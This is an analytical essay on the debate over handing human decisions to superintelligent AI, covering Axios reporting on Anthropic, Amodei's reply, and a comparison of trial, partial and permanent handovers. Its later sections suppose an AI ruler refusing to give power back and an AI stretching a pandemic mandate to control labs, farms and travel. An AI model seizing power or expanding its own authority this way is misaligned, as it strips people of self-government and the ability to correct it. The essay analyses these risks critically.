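Most of this argument took place on blogs until 25 November, when Mills reported in Axios that people at Anthropic commonly believe superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions. Her unnamed sources, who were familiar with internal discussions, described a consensus among some employees, not a company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

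The Amodei remarks that Mills quotes are narrower than the view she attributes to employees. In February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people based on what the systems thought it made sense to reward in them. Mills also cites an Anthropic slide, made public by a lawsuit, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts it went through full corporate approval.

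Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handing over control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier in the month Sam Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills presents both remarks as part of growing pushback against the view. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the view a "silent consensus" and told Axios that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it thinks a handover would be good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected that description.

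Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes handing governance to AI, but said that giving it more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

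Mowshowitz thinks this matches what Amodei has consistently said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists co-founder Tom Brown as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview.

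Colleagues' beliefs are only weak evidence of what Amodei believes. His denial is also fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and most Americans dislike the idea of AI rule. The same applies to Altman and Wang, whose companies also need public goodwill. None of the three has publicly supported handing over government, and outsiders can't tell what they think privately.

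Amodei's distinction between governing and automating tasks is useful, but some tasks involve both. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it. An AI could predict who would benefit more, but whether to favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first is a political choice, even though it comes up during a medical task. People could keep control of that choice by making it in advance and letting the AI apply it. However, they would have to identify each such choice beforehand, and an AI running thousands of tasks would face many that nobody had thought about.

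### What it would take to refuse

Mowshowitz opposes a handover but is unimpressed by most others who oppose it. He says leaders of AI companies mostly know that a handover is deeply unwanted, have no better solution, and hope wiser AI will help people find one. He sums this up as "The Plan is No Plan". Apart from not building superintelligence, the alternatives seem to him worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

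Competition causes the instability. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observes that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal was. Unplanned drift could therefore lead to much the same result as a deliberate handover. Parekh hopes instead for billions of AI systems working for eight billion people. That would avoid a single ruler, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to let those systems decide.

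This is a good argument that people who reject a handover also need a way to limit AI, such as the thresholds OpenAI has proposed, but a weak one for handing over soon. If people can delay superintelligence, they can also delay this decision until they know more, and even *AI 2040* puts it at the end of a ten-year slowdown. If they can't, they would be choosing a permanent ruler under the conditions least likely to produce a good one.

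### A trial, a partial mandate or a permanent transfer

Handing over doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. People hand over trust when they put AI where it could do enormous harm if it were misaligned, for instance by letting it automate AI research and joining it to the military. They might go on making the decisions themselves for a long time after that. Three forms of handover differ in how much they depend on the AI's willingness to give power back:

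| Form | What people hand over | Would the AI have to be willing to give power back? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | The final say, for a fixed time | Yes, unless people could still remove it by force |
| Partial mandate | The final say on certain subjects | Only on those subjects, if people stayed strong enough to enforce the limits |
| Permanent transfer | The final say on everything | Not for the plan to work, but entirely if people changed their minds |

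The Roman republic used trial periods. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for centuries the dictators stepped down on time. Afterwards they had to live among armed citizens and other powerful families. Julius Caesar had an army loyal to him personally, and in 44 BC he became dictator for life.

A trial of an AI ruler also can't test how the AI behaves when it can't lose power unless people give up the ability to remove it. By then they have already made the permanent transfer and are relying on the AI to end it. A trial would still be a good way to find out whether AI governs competently and whether people like living under it, though people would need to keep practising government themselves in the meantime.

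A partial mandate is safer if people choose the subject well. An AI that had the final say on cancer research would have little power over anything else, while one that controlled every army could take control of everything else at any time. Someone also has to decide where a mandate ends. German lawyers call the power to decide the limits of one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court and the European Union's highest court disagreed over whether the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds, and each thought it had the final say. An AI with a mandate to prevent pandemics could argue that it needed to control laboratories, farms and travel. If the AI could also decide whether that argument was correct, its mandate would have no real limit.

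For a permanent transfer, the question is what people would lose by giving up the way back. Suppose human government is worth 60 points, rule by a good AI is worth 100, and rule by a bad one is worth nothing. If people are 80% sure that the AI is good, a permanent handover is worth 80 points on average. Now suppose that keeping enough skills and equipment to take power back costs 5 points while a good AI rules, and that escaping from a bad AI leaves people with 50. If r is the chance that they could escape:

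value of a reversible handover = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 × r = 76 + 10r

The reversible handover is better if r is above 0.4. If the way back depends on the AI's consent, r is close to zero, because a bad AI wouldn't agree to give up control. People would then have given something up for a safeguard that fails when they need it. To protect people from a bad AI, the way back has to work without the AI's cooperation, and a godlike intelligence might leave no such way.

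The AI's willingness to give back control would matter more if the AI turned out to be good and people changed their minds. A later generation might find life under a perfect government pointless and want to make its own mistakes again. A kind AI might let them try only if it valued human self-rule as well as their welfare. Zhou hopes that if "power-seeking men" hand the writing of humanity's story to a machine, it will remember what people like him wrote and "hand the pen right back".
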